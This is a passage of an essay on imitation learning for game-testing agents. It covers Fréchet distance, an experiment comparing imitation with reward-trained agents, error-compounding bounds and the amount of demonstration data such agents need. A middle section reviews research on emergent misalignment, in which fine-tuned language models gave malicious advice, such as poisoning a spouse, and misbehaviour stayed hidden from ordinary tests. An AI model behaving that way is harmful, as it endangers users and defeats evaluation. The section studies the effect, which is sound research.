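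This doesn't give a faster way to compute the Fréchet distance. The new algorithms solve formulas directly, without comparing two long lists of vectors, so they don't settle whether that comparison can be done faster. Huang and colleagues explain that the lower bounds for the Fréchet distance still follow from the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, which assumes that the comparison can't be done much faster than in n² time. SETH implies this hypothesis, but the hypothesis can be true even though SETH is false. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow makes the same point about results derived from SETH in general.

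Still, the case for the lower bound has weakened. Until October, a strongly subquadratic algorithm for curves would have implied a breakthrough on formulas that most researchers thought unlikely. That breakthrough has now happened without such an algorithm, though it has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

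Researchers have improved the exact algorithms by small factors, which the lower bound permits. Cheng and Huang (2024), in *Fréchet Distance in Subquadratic Time*, presented the first algorithm for the continuous version that was meant to be faster than n² by a factor that grows with n. Chan and Hair (2026), in *Shaving Two Logs for Discrete and Continuous Fréchet Distance*, say it lacks details on how to get from testing one leash length to finding the shortest. Their own algorithms take n²/log² n time for both versions, ignoring smaller factors.

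For the discrete version, Chan and Hair first narrow the answer to an interval that contains very few of the gaps between points, then divide the table into blocks. In most blocks, every gap lies either below or above the interval, so its exact size no longer matters and the algorithm can fill in many entries at once from precomputed results. It computes the few remaining blocks in the ordinary way. At 300 steps, the overhead would probably take more time than the method saves.

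Researchers have made much more progress on approximating the distance. *SETH Says* (2018) showed that, under an assumption of the same kind, no strongly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of less than 3. For a long time, the algorithms much faster than n² had errors that grew with path length. *Constant Approximation of Fréchet Distance in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (2025) gave the first such algorithm with a fixed factor, just over 7, and *(5+ε)-Approximation of Fréchet Distance in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (2026) lowered this to just over 5. Another algorithm from 2026 achieves a factor just over 3, which is almost the best that the 2018 lower bound allows.

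Huang and colleagues' algorithm runs in time n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero, so its running time can be close to the time needed to read the paths. Its guaranteed approximation factor does not depend on the number of points, but their bound on that factor grows extremely fast as ε gets smaller.

Such estimates are too coarse for judging imitation. With a guarantee of a factor of 3, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 for agent B and from 1 to 3 for agent A, so B might appear worse than A. Better guarantees are possible for c-packed curves, which Huang and colleagues describe. The length of such a curve inside any circle of radius r is at most c times r. A straight path has c = 2, while the path of an agent that paces up and down in a corner has a large c. If c is small, known algorithms can approximate the true distance to within any chosen percentage in nearly linear time.

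The simple table is usually enough for comparing an agent with its demonstrator. Checking 1,000 rollouts of 300 steps against ten demonstrations takes 900 million entries, which an efficient program can probably compute in seconds. The faster methods become useful for much longer paths or much larger collections, such as years of vehicle tracks.

### The Fréchet inception distance

Readers of machine-learning papers are likely to meet Fréchet's name in a different measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which researchers use to evaluate image generators. They pass a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception, a neural network trained to classify pictures, and collect the numbers it computes for each image. They then summarise each set of numbers by a Gaussian distribution and measure how far apart the two distributions are. If there were only one number per image,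 with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the result would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)².

Wu traces this measure to Fréchet's 1957 paper on the distance between two probability distributions, published half a century after his thesis. It is a form of the Wasserstein distance, the family of measures that Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning turns into a reward. It also pairs the members of two collections, but it averages over the pairs instead of taking the largest gap, and the pairs can come in any order.

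The formula gives 0 for the path through corridor positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and the reverse path, because their means and standard deviations are equal. But the Fréchet distance between the two paths is 3 metres, the length of the corridor.

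## Does imitation give the designer more control?

Sestini and colleagues used three game levels to test their argument that imitation gives the designer more control. On each level, they trained one agent by imitation and two by reinforcement learning, then measured the Fréchet distance between each agent's rollouts and the demonstrations. If a demonstration determines how a task is done and a reward does not, the imitation agent should be closest to the demonstrations on every level. It was closest on two levels, but on the other a reward-trained agent was much closer.

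### The experiment

The levels belong to a three-dimensional sandbox navigation game in which a user can move the goal, the starting point, the walls and moving parts such as elevators. All agents have the same seven actions.

- Door: this is the level with the button and the closed door. After training, the researchers added and removed objects to see whether the agent could still cope.
- Bridge: the agent rides an elevator, presses a button that creates a bridge, shoots down a wall and walks to the goal. The aim was only to reproduce this sequence, so there was no test in a changed level.
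- City: the agent crosses a large city. The researchers recorded demonstrations in an unfinished version and tested the agent in one that changed every two seconds.

Sestini and colleagues trained the imitator with DAgger, recording about four play-throughs for the first round and then adding as many corrections as the agent needed. They trained both reinforcement learning agents with identical settings of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. One agent received the simple reward for getting closer to the goal, and the other received the hand-tuned reward with intermediate goals along a path.

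The results are means and standard deviations over five training runs. Success is the share of attempts that reached the goal, and a lower distance means a closer match to the demonstrations.

| Level | Agent | Success | Training hours | Success in a changed level | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door | Imitation | 0.95 ± 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 6.84 ± 0.34 |
| Door | Simple reward | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 5.00 | 0.90 ± 0.00 | 8.37 ± 0.27 |
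| Door | Tuned reward | 0.95 ± 0.00 | 4.48 | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 8.13 ± 0.20 |
| Bridge | Imitation | 0.90 ± 0.02 | 0.06 | – | 7.73 ± 1.10 |
| Bridge | Simple reward | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 18.18 | – | 28.11 ± 0.41 |
| Bridge | Tuned reward | 0.92 ± 0.03 | 13.56 | – | 9.53 ± 1.37 |
| City | Imitation | 0.81 ± 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 46.07 ± 1.03 |
| City | Simple reward | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 16.49 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 80.22 ± 0.53 |
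| City | Tuned reward | 0.86 ± 0.05 | 4.12 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | 16.79 ± 2.12 |

### The door and the bridge

On the door level, the imitator came 1.29 closer to the demonstrations than the tuned-reward agent. The runs varied much less than that, so the difference is probably real, but it is small compared with the imitator's remaining distance of 6.84 from the demonstrations. The two reward-trained agents differed by just 0.24, even though only one of their rewards described a route. Perhaps the level leaves little choice of route, since every agent has to visit the button and then the door.

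On the bridge level, the imitator led the tuned-reward agent by 1.80. Individual runs varied by more than 1 for both agents, and with five runs each, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

The simple-reward agent is harder to interpret. Sestini and colleagues report that reinforcement learning produced an agent that reached the goal on the bridge level by another route, but they don't specify which agent. In their table, the simple-reward agent has a success rate of zero on that level in all five runs. They may mean the tuned-reward agent, which usually reached the goal. But its reward led it through the intermediate goals, and its distance from the demonstrations was close to the imitator's, so it can't often have taken a very different route. The agent they describe may instead have come from a run outside the table.

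This matters because the anecdote is the paper's most direct evidence that a reward-trained agent ignores the designer's intentions. The simple-reward agent's Fréchet distance of 28.11 can't replace it, because the control argument is about agents that succeed in their own way, and this agent got stuck halfway. Its path ends far from the goal, so the distance would be large whatever route it was taking.

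The description of the simple reward is also inconsistent. In the text, it rises progressively as the agent approaches the goal, but the table's caption describes it as sparse, which usually means that the agent is rewarded only on arrival. The agent would have had to complete the whole sequence by chance before learning anything from a sparse reward, whereas a progressive reward may have led it to stop at whatever spot was nearest to the goal, such as in front of a closed door.

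### The city

Sestini and colleagues wanted the city agent always to follow the demonstrated path, so the Fréchet distance is the most important score there. The imitator's distance was 2.7 times that of the tuned-reward agent. The tuned-reward agent also did better in the changed city and slightly better in the original one, and its only disadvantage was a longer training time.

The imitator's failures, which made up 19% of its attempts, are unlikely to explain this result, although failures can add a lot to an average distance. If the imitator's successful rollouts had matched the tuned-reward agent's average distance from the demonstrations, its failed ones would have had to average about 171 for the overall average to be 46. Even the simple-reward agent, which never arrived, averaged 80.

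So many of the imitator's successful rollouts probably strayed far from the demonstrated path. Errors have more time to compound on a long route, and an agent that always receives the direction of the goal can leave the demonstrated street and still reach the goal. That would be close to how reward-trained agents should behave if the control argument is right.

Sestini and colleagues describe the tuned-reward agent's results as "slightly better" and the overall outcome as not very different. That description is fair for the success rates but not for the distances. Electronic Arts' own summary, *SEED Applies Machine Learning Research*, describes the imitation agent as better at imitating demonstrated gameplay and does not mention the exception.

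The tuned reward did so well because its author had written the route into it. Its intermediate goals roughly record the course of the street, much as the tracking reward in *DeepMimic* contains a recorded motion. Rewards therefore differ in how much freedom they leave the agent in earning its score. A reward for arriving leaves the route open, but a designer can restrict it by rewarding the agent for passing a series of points in order, and can restrict it further by adding points.

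A narrower claim is that demonstrations give more control than a reward for getting closer to the goal. The evidence comes almost entirely from the door level, the only one where the simple-reward agent ever reached the goal. There the imitator came closer by 1.53.

### What the distance leaves out

Sestini and colleagues call their measure the "3D Fréchet distance". They don't specify whether it is discrete or continuous, what its units are, or how they combined the distances between several rollouts and several demonstrations.

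Suppose the designer demonstrates crossing a square twice, once along each side, and the two paths are 40 metres apart at the widest point. An agent that copies one path exactly is 0 metres from that path and 40 from the other. An agent that walks down the middle is 20 metres from both. If the score is the average distance to the demonstrations, both agents get 20. If it is the distance to the nearest demonstration, the first agent gets 0 and the second gets 20.

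It is also unclear whether the corrections counted as demonstrations. A correction that begins halfway through a level would be far from any complete rollout, even if the agent played well.

The ranking within a level should be fairly reliable, assuming that the researchers treated all three agents alike. The choice of average can't explain the city result either, since the tuned-reward agent scored 16.79 against what were presumably the same demonstrations. But without units or a comparison between one demonstration and another, we can't tell whether a score of 6.84 on the door level means that the agent copied the demonstrations closely or only loosely.

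### Could a designer have written the tuned reward?

Sestini and colleagues respond to the city result by arguing that a designer could not feasibly reproduce the tuned reward, because doing so requires a very specific function and many rounds of adjustment. This is reasonable for the designers they have in mind, since only one of the 16 they surveyed reported more than a low level of machine-learning knowledge.

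However, the reply shifts the claim from methods to users, whom the experiment did not test. The researchers appear to have recorded the demonstrations themselves, and no designer tried to write a reward.

Part of the tuned reward might be easier to supply than the reply suggests. Designers using the tool already have to list the objects the agent should know about, which can include intermediate goals. A programmer could write one general function that rewards the agent for reaching these goals in order, and designers would only have to mark them in each level. Somebody would still have to find sensible sizes for the rewards.

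Language models can now do some of the work of designing rewards. *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (2025) describes a language model that repeatedly revises a game agent's reward based on the agent's behaviour. The resulting rewards were competitive with those of a human expert, although the expert reached a higher peak performance. *RF-Agent* (2026) uses a tree search in which a language model writes many candidate rewards and improves the promising ones using results from other branches. It outperformed earlier methods that use language models to write rewards.

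These methods weaken the claim that only an expert can tune a reward, but the designer still has to specify the route. A language model has no information about which street the designer prefers unless the designer marks it, describes it or walks down it.

### What the designers asked for

These are all nine of the designers' average ratings, from 1 (not so important) to 7 (very important):

| Trait | What the agent can do | Mean | Standard deviation |
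|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Go beyond the demonstrations and find bugs | 6.81 | 0.40 |
| Generalisation | Adapt to variations of a situation | 6.50 | 0.73 |
| Interpretability | Report when and why it fails | 6.50 | 1.03 |
| Feedback | Report when it has enough demonstrations | 6.00 | 0.96 |
| Personas | Behave in different ways | 5.87 | 1.31 |
| Fine tuning | Change its behaviour after the first training | 5.62 | 1.50 |
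| Efficiency | Learn from as few demonstrations as possible | 5.50 | 1.21 |
| Imitation | Replicate the demonstrations exactly | 4.56 | 1.63 |
| Controllability | Follow the designer's control instead of acting autonomously | 4.18 | 1.68 |

The controllability score doesn't necessarily mean that designers don't care about control, or that it doesn't matter which method provides more of it. The question described controllability as "having control over the agent behavior vs complete autonomy", so a designer who wanted an agent to work unattended would have rated it low even while expecting to correct the agent afterwards. Fine tuning, which is arguably a form of control, scored 5.62.

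With 16 respondents and answers this scattered, the true average for controllability could also plausibly be anywhere from 3.3 to 5.1, so its ranking below imitation is weak evidence of a real difference. Some of the survey's percentages don't fit 16 respondents. For example, the 83.3% who use no automatic validation would be 15 people out of 18.

Even so, the high marks for exploration and generalisation are hard to dismiss, and the written comments support them. One participant objected that human players play very differently from bots. Another thought that showing an agent how to recover from a mistake "should not be on the level designer". This second comment is a problem for the control argument, which depends on designers correcting the agent by demonstration.

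Sestini and colleagues report that 93% of the designers thought the agents could help with checking their content, while 23.5% thought the method could completely replace scripting. But the designers had watched a video of the tool and had not trained an agent themselves, so their answers are evidence of what they want from a testing agent but can't show whether imitation would have given them more control than a reward.

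### Demonstrations can teach more than the designer meant

A Fréchet distance measures how closely an agent copies the designer's demonstrations. But in experiments with language models, training on a narrow set of demonstrations also changed behaviour that the demonstrations did not include.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples of programming requests answered with insecure code. This is behavioural cloning with text as the action. The examples did not label the code as insecure. As expected, the models wrote insecure code, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending that a user who was tired of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze.

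Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that this happened 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never gave such answers. The effect was weaker in the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the question asked for code. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

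One control dataset paired the same requests with secure code. Another kept the insecure code but had users explicitly request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the models broadly malicious in the original tests. Since both insecure datasets contained the same code, the difference between their effects must have come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching context explains the code without any bad intention on the assistant's part.

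What a model learns from a demonstration may depend partly on the reasons the demonstration implies. A record of actions often leaves those reasons unclear. If a designer walks around a patch of grass, the recording does not show whether the grass is dangerous or the designer just happened to go that way.

### Why the misalignment spreads

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the effect to a character that the model could already play. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they reproduced the effect by fine-tuning models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active after the harmful training. Amplifying it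 in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, adds that the training also weakens other features, and that reactivating some of them can restore good behaviour.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the erosion of the model's earlier safety training. An experiment by Wang and colleagues counts against this as a full explanation. When they repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

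The persona account has critics too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation from nearby examples. They measured how far each of 822 chat questions was from the average training example in the original model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers picked the best-performing layer of each network and averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, so the link would be weaker for a single question. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers would become.

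Format also mattered. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also found that a model instructed to act evil does so regardless of the distance, and they take this as evidence against a change of persona. It does seem to rule out a complete switch of character. But distance better explains where the malicious answers appear than why they are malicious rather than just wrong, so both accounts may be partly right.

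The size of the effect varies widely. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible result. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, though the training method may have left much of the Qwen model untouched. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight original questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. A designer who relied on those questions, the usual test, would have missed the change. Domingues and colleagues regard the cause as unresolved.

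### Whether corrections remove it

The control argument assumes that a designer can correct a bad agent by demonstrating the right behaviour. At first this seemed to work very well. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code returned it to 0% misalignment.

Later experiments are less encouraging. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated harmful and sound financial advice while training a smaller model. Forty sound examples seemed enough to repair it, but the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared.

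Corrections can also hide a problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in training, 22.3% were misaligned. Training on good examples after the insecure code, rather than mixing the two, worked better. After 10,000 good examples, 0.41% of answers were misaligned with the Python instruction and almost none without it.

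Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the dataset in which users ask for insecure code to use in teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on it still behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar teaching context. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%. The 2025 finding of no misalignment was therefore correct for the questions asked at the time, but it does not hold for every model and every question.

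This evidence counts against the premise that a demonstration determines behaviour, but it does not show that a reward does so any better. Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a reward for incorrect answers, and it became misaligned. Their results were milder for data written by people, where models became broadly misaligned only if they were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent.

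A small game-testing network trained only on recordings of one level presumably has no villains in its training data, so it can't fall back on acting like one. The risk matters more for studios that fine-tune a general-purpose model on recorded play. With either kind of agent, a designer who corrects a mistake at the door should then test the agent at similar-looking doors as well as on the usual route.

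### What would settle the question

Sestini and colleagues' experiment could not separate control from success, because most of the agents that missed the demonstrated route by a wide margin also missed the goal. A better test would use levels that an agent can finish in several ways, and would put the tools in the hands of designers:

1. Pick one of the possible routes at random for each designer, and later ask for a different one.
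2. Give the designers equal working time with each method. They could record demonstrations, mark intermediate goals for a ready-made reward, describe the route to a language model that writes the reward, or combine these.
3. Count how often each agent reaches the goal and, among those successes, how often it takes the chosen route.
4. Report the agents' Fréchet distances next to the distances between a designer's own recordings, with the version and the averaging rule stated.
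5. Repeat the test in altered levels and from starting points that no demonstration covers.

The comparison between demonstrations and marked intermediate goals would be the most informative part, since the city result suggests that marking goals might work better. If designers got their chosen route more often by demonstrating it, the argument that imitation gives them more control would hold. If marking a few points on the map worked as well, speed would be the main reason left to use imitation in game testing.

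## How much time and how many demonstrations imitation takes

Sestini and colleagues say that their method needs "little effort and time", and their training times support this. On the door level, for example, their method trained in 0.02 hours, against 4.48 for the tuned reward. But 0.02 hours is 72 seconds, which probably leaves out the time someone spent playing the level and correcting the agent. The reinforcement learning figures presumably leave out the time spent tuning the reward. A fair comparison has to include the computer's time, the demonstrator's time and the time spent tuning the reward.

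The demonstrator's time depends on how many recordings the agent needs, and this depends largely on what happens after the agent makes a mistake.

### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaving the designer's path at each step of a 100-step level, and never returns once it leaves. The chance that it is still on the path after t steps is 0.99^t, so the average number of steps off the path is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t from t = 1 to t = 100, which is about 37. With only a 1% chance of error at each step, the agent therefore spends, on average, more than a third of the level in places the designer never went.

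If the agent gets back within three steps of each slip, it spends only about three steps off the path, because it slips about once per level. The same calculation for other slip rates and lengths gives these averages:

| Chance of a slip per step | Steps in the level | Steps off the path, no recovery | Steps off the path, recovery within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 3 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 6 |
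| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.6 |

When slips are rare and permanent, doubling the length of the level almost quadruples the time off the path, because the agent has twice as many chances to slip and each slip lasts twice as long on average. If the agent can recover from slips, the time off the path only doubles.

Ross and colleagues saw the problem in Super Mario Bros. Their demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so its recordings never showed Mario standing right next to one. The cloned agent often got stuck in that position. More recordings did not help, because they contained the same early jumps.

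### A quadratic bound and a linear one

Ross and colleagues state general bounds for both cases. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the agent is off the path. For behavioural cloning, ε is the average probability that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's in the states the demonstrator visits. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, the bound follows in four steps:

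1. Until the agent first picks a different action, it is in the same kinds of states as the demonstrator would be.
2. The chance that the first difference comes at a given step is therefore at most the error rate at that step. Over all T steps, these chances add up to at most Tε.
3. After that the recordings guarantee nothing, so the agent may pay the full cost at every remaining step, which is at most T.
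4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × Tε = T²ε.

With T = 100 and ε = 1%, the bound is 100 steps, which is uninformative because the whole level is 100 steps long. With ε = 0.01%, it is one step. In some problems the total loss does grow this way, so no better bound is possible without further assumptions.

For the linear bound, ε is measured in the states that the agent itself visits. The bound also depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent plays the first k steps and the demonstrator plays the rest, moving the handover one step later makes a difference only when the two disagree at that step, and then it adds at most u. Giving the agent the whole level takes T such moves, so the extra cost is at most uTε, which is three steps when u = 3, T = 100 and ε = 1%.

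DAgger is designed to achieve this bound by collecting the demonstrator's actions in the states the agent reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that after roughly uT rounds, at least one of its policies comes within a constant of the bound, with ε as the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The proof assumes unlimited rollouts in each round and a bowl-shaped training objective with a single lowest point. Neural networks' training objectives don't have this shape. If one mistake can send the agent over a drop, u may be as large as T, which would make the linear bound no better than the quadratic one.

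DAgger worked well on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A person labelled about 1,000 images per lap with the correct steering, at five images a second, so each lap took a little over three minutes. An agent trained by behavioural cloning fell off the track just as often after more laps of demonstration. The DAgger agent almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15, or about 50 minutes of labelled driving.

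### When cloning avoids the penalty

The quadratic bound treats ε as fixed, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) account for this in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They look at the share of whole play-throughs in which the agent and the demonstrator disagree at least once. This share is the same whichever of them is playing, because they are in the same states until they first disagree.

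For cloning with the usual log-probability objective, they prove that with probability 1 − δ,

J(demonstrator) − J(agent) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where J is the expected total reward, R is the largest possible total, n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from. The length of the level does not appear. If the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal, the guarantee is the same for 1,000 steps as for 100. If the agent can earn a point at every step, R grows with the length, so the loss grows linearly rather than quadratically.

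The result has three conditions:

- The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.
- One of the available policies matches the demonstrator exactly.
- The agent uses one policy throughout, not a separately trained one for each step.

Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on cloning in general. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, agents trained by cloning did no worse on longer tasks than on shorter ones.

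The kart experiment is consistent with this. Its steering rule was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, which probably could not reproduce a person's driving, and the person probably did not steer the same way every time. A designer's play varies too. For a demonstrator whose actions vary, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

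The formula is a poor guide to how many demonstrations to record. With a million possible policies, δ = 5% and R = 1, it takes 1,400 demonstrations to guarantee a success rate within ten percentage points of the designer's. Sestini and colleagues started with about four demonstrations and added corrections.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue again for interaction by counting labelled states instead of whole play-throughs. In their version of DAgger, the agent plays and the demonstrator labels one state from each rollout. They prove that this has a better guarantee than cloning if labelling a state takes much less than R/μ times the effort of recording a step. μ is the most reward that one mistake can lose if the demonstrator then takes over, much like u above. If a level offers 300 points and a mistake loses at most 3, R/μ is 100, and labelling is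 worthwhile even if it takes ten times the effort of recording. If one mistake can lose everything, R/μ is 1 and the advantage disappears.

On several of four simulated control tasks, Li and Zhang's method matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier tasks. The demonstrators were trained neural networks, so the tests did not measure how long a person would take to label a state. Li and Zhang note that a short stretch of corrective play may take less effort than labelling each of its states. That favours Sestini and colleagues' approach, in which the designer takes back the controller.

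### Why continuous actions can bring it back

Foster and colleagues' guarantee works only if the agent can choose exactly the same action as the demonstrator. This is realistic when the agent chooses among seven buttons, but not when it turns a steering wheel. Turning the wheel 12.36 degrees when the demonstrator turned it 12.37 counts as a mistake, so the agent will make one at nearly every step.

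The alternative is to measure how close the two actions are, but closeness guarantees much less. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems that look easy because the demonstrator acts smoothly and predictably and the effects of any disturbance die out quickly. If the imitator also acts smoothly and predictably, its error in use over T steps can still be proportional to 1.05^T times the error achievable on the recordings, up to a ceiling. This factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

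The proof uses two versions of a system, each with its own demonstrator, and recordings that don't contain enough information to tell the two versions apart. Each demonstrator's corrections keep one version steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would imitate either demonstrator poorly. An imitator that stays close to the recordings will therefore destabilise one version, where its small errors grow at every step. In a simulation of such a system, an agent that did nothing was eventually closer to the right path than any trained agent.

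The result covers every method that learns from recordings alone, including those that infer a reward from them, but only if the learned policy is simple in this sense. Simchowitz and colleagues found that other kinds of policy coped better, including those that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) and those that produce an action by gradually removing noise from random numbers (diffusion policies). Ordinary cloning can also work if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states. But changing the type of policy is not enough in systems where disturbances grow by themselves.

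*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, which is an easy way to widen the range of situations the demonstrations cover. A game could nudge the character at random while the designer plays and record how the designer steers back. In theory, this makes DAgger's repeated rounds of questions unnecessary.

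Exponential growth is a worst case. Foster and colleagues' walking robot also had continuous actions, but its cloned policy did not get worse as tasks got longer.

### How much an expert can save

Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) prove in *Deeply AggreVaTeD* that imitation can be exponentially faster than reinforcement learning. In their example, an agent moves down a tree, goes left or right at each fork, and receives a penalty only at the end. A tree with 20 levels has about a million states and half a million end points.

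An agent that learns by trial and error has to try the end points to find out which have low loss. Its regret, the extra loss it incurs during learning compared with the best policy, is at least of order √(SN), where S is the number of states and N the number of attempts. With an expert, the agent can instead be told how much loss each direction would eventually lead to if the expert took over after the turn. The answer at the first fork rules out half the tree, the next rules out half of what remains, and so on, so the regret is of order ln S. For a million states, ln S is about 14, while √(SN) is about 1,000√N.

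The proof needs an expert who plays perfectly and can state the cost of every action, including those the expert would never take, whereas a recording contains only the chosen action. Stating these costs requires a definition of cost, so someone still has to write a reward. If the expert's estimates are noisy but right on average, the advantage in the tree is still exponential. For problems in general, Sun and colleagues establish a smaller, polynomial advantage.

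Their experiments show a similar advantage on simulated robots. In one task, swinging up a two-part pendulum, standard reinforcement learning failed to improve at all in 6 of 10 trials, while the imitator ended up 5.8% better than its expert. But the expert was itself trained by reinforcement learning, and the comparison does not count that training. Using a human demonstrator would avoid it, though a person is unlikely to supply such detailed estimates.

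### Hours of play in practice

Agents for testing games can be trained with little data. *Quickly Training Game-Playing Agents with Machine Learning* (Haller and Moraldo, 2021) describes a Google system with which a developer alternates between playing and watching the agent play. It often trains a useful agent in under an hour on one machine. The system needs less data because it gives the agent directions and distances instead of pixels. It also limits each agent to a task of a few minutes, and developers combine several agents with simple scripts to test longer stretches of play.

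Sony's game-testing agent needed somewhat more. *Robust Imitation Learning for Automated Game Testing* (Amadori, Bradley and colleagues, 2024) uses imitation because it can learn from recordings of people playing and does not require building the training system into the game. The agent drives and shoots, using one network to clone button presses and another to score possible joystick movements and pick the best. Scoring the movements avoids a common failure in which the agent averages left and right turns around an obstacle and drives straight into it.

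Amadori and colleagues trained the agent on "several hours" of play and say other approaches need several hundred. The agent survived whole matches but averaged only two kills. That may be enough for finding crashes, but a studio that wants convincing opponents would need more. In *Autonomous Agents for Complex Simulations*, Togelius and Saremi trained bots for a two-against-two shooter on just under 50 hours of play. They used players of varied skill so that they could train separate novice and expert versions.

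Agents that play from the screen use far more demonstrations. For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) collected more than 8,300 hours of play by experienced players, about four years of full-time work for one person. They trained models on eight H100 graphics processors. Their best model is competitive with human players in several 3D games, mainly ones that require little planning.

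Yue and colleagues trained models on 6%, 12%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data to measure how much the extra hours helped. The error in predicting players' key presses followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cuts the error by about the same proportion. Going from 4,000 hours to 8,000 therefore gives roughly the same relative improvement as going from 500 to 1,000, but requires eight times as many extra hours.

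More data also reduced causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a signal that merely accompanies the right action. A driving agent may learn to brake when its own brake lights are on, and a game agent may learn to repeat its previous key press regardless of what is on the screen. Yue and colleagues still added human corrections for situations where the agent got stuck, but these corrections made up less than 1% of the data.

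More demonstrations don't always improve results. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) reports tests of agents trained to play a table-top ball game on between 80,000 and 5 million steps of synthetic demonstrations. The agents trained on more data hit the ball more often, but their results did not measurably improve. The paper attributes this to compounding error, because collisions pushed the agent's peg into areas the demonstrations did not cover, and the peg drifted to the wall. The network, which had two layers of 64 units, may also have been too small to represent the demonstrator's policy however much data it received.

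Developers can reduce the demonstrator's work in several ways:

- Existing recordings: *NitroGen* draws on 40,000 hours of public video from more than 1,000 games. After further training on an unfamiliar game, *NitroGen* completed up to 52% more tasks than a model trained from scratch. A studio with an unreleased game would still have to record that further training data itself.
- Scripted players: *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) uses 150.3 hours of play by scripted teachers in Minecraft and Roblox, which replaces the human player but requires working scripts.
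- Altered copies of recordings: Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*, added noise to recorded states or rescaled them to prepare an agent for unfamiliar levels. Some combinations helped a great deal, but the results varied widely between training runs.

Computing often takes less time than collecting the demonstrations. *Cortex* (2026), an agent for the shooter Quake, learns from 474.7 hours of human play. One pass through a sample of that data takes 3.3 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, after a one-time step that turns the images into numbers.

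### What faster simulators change

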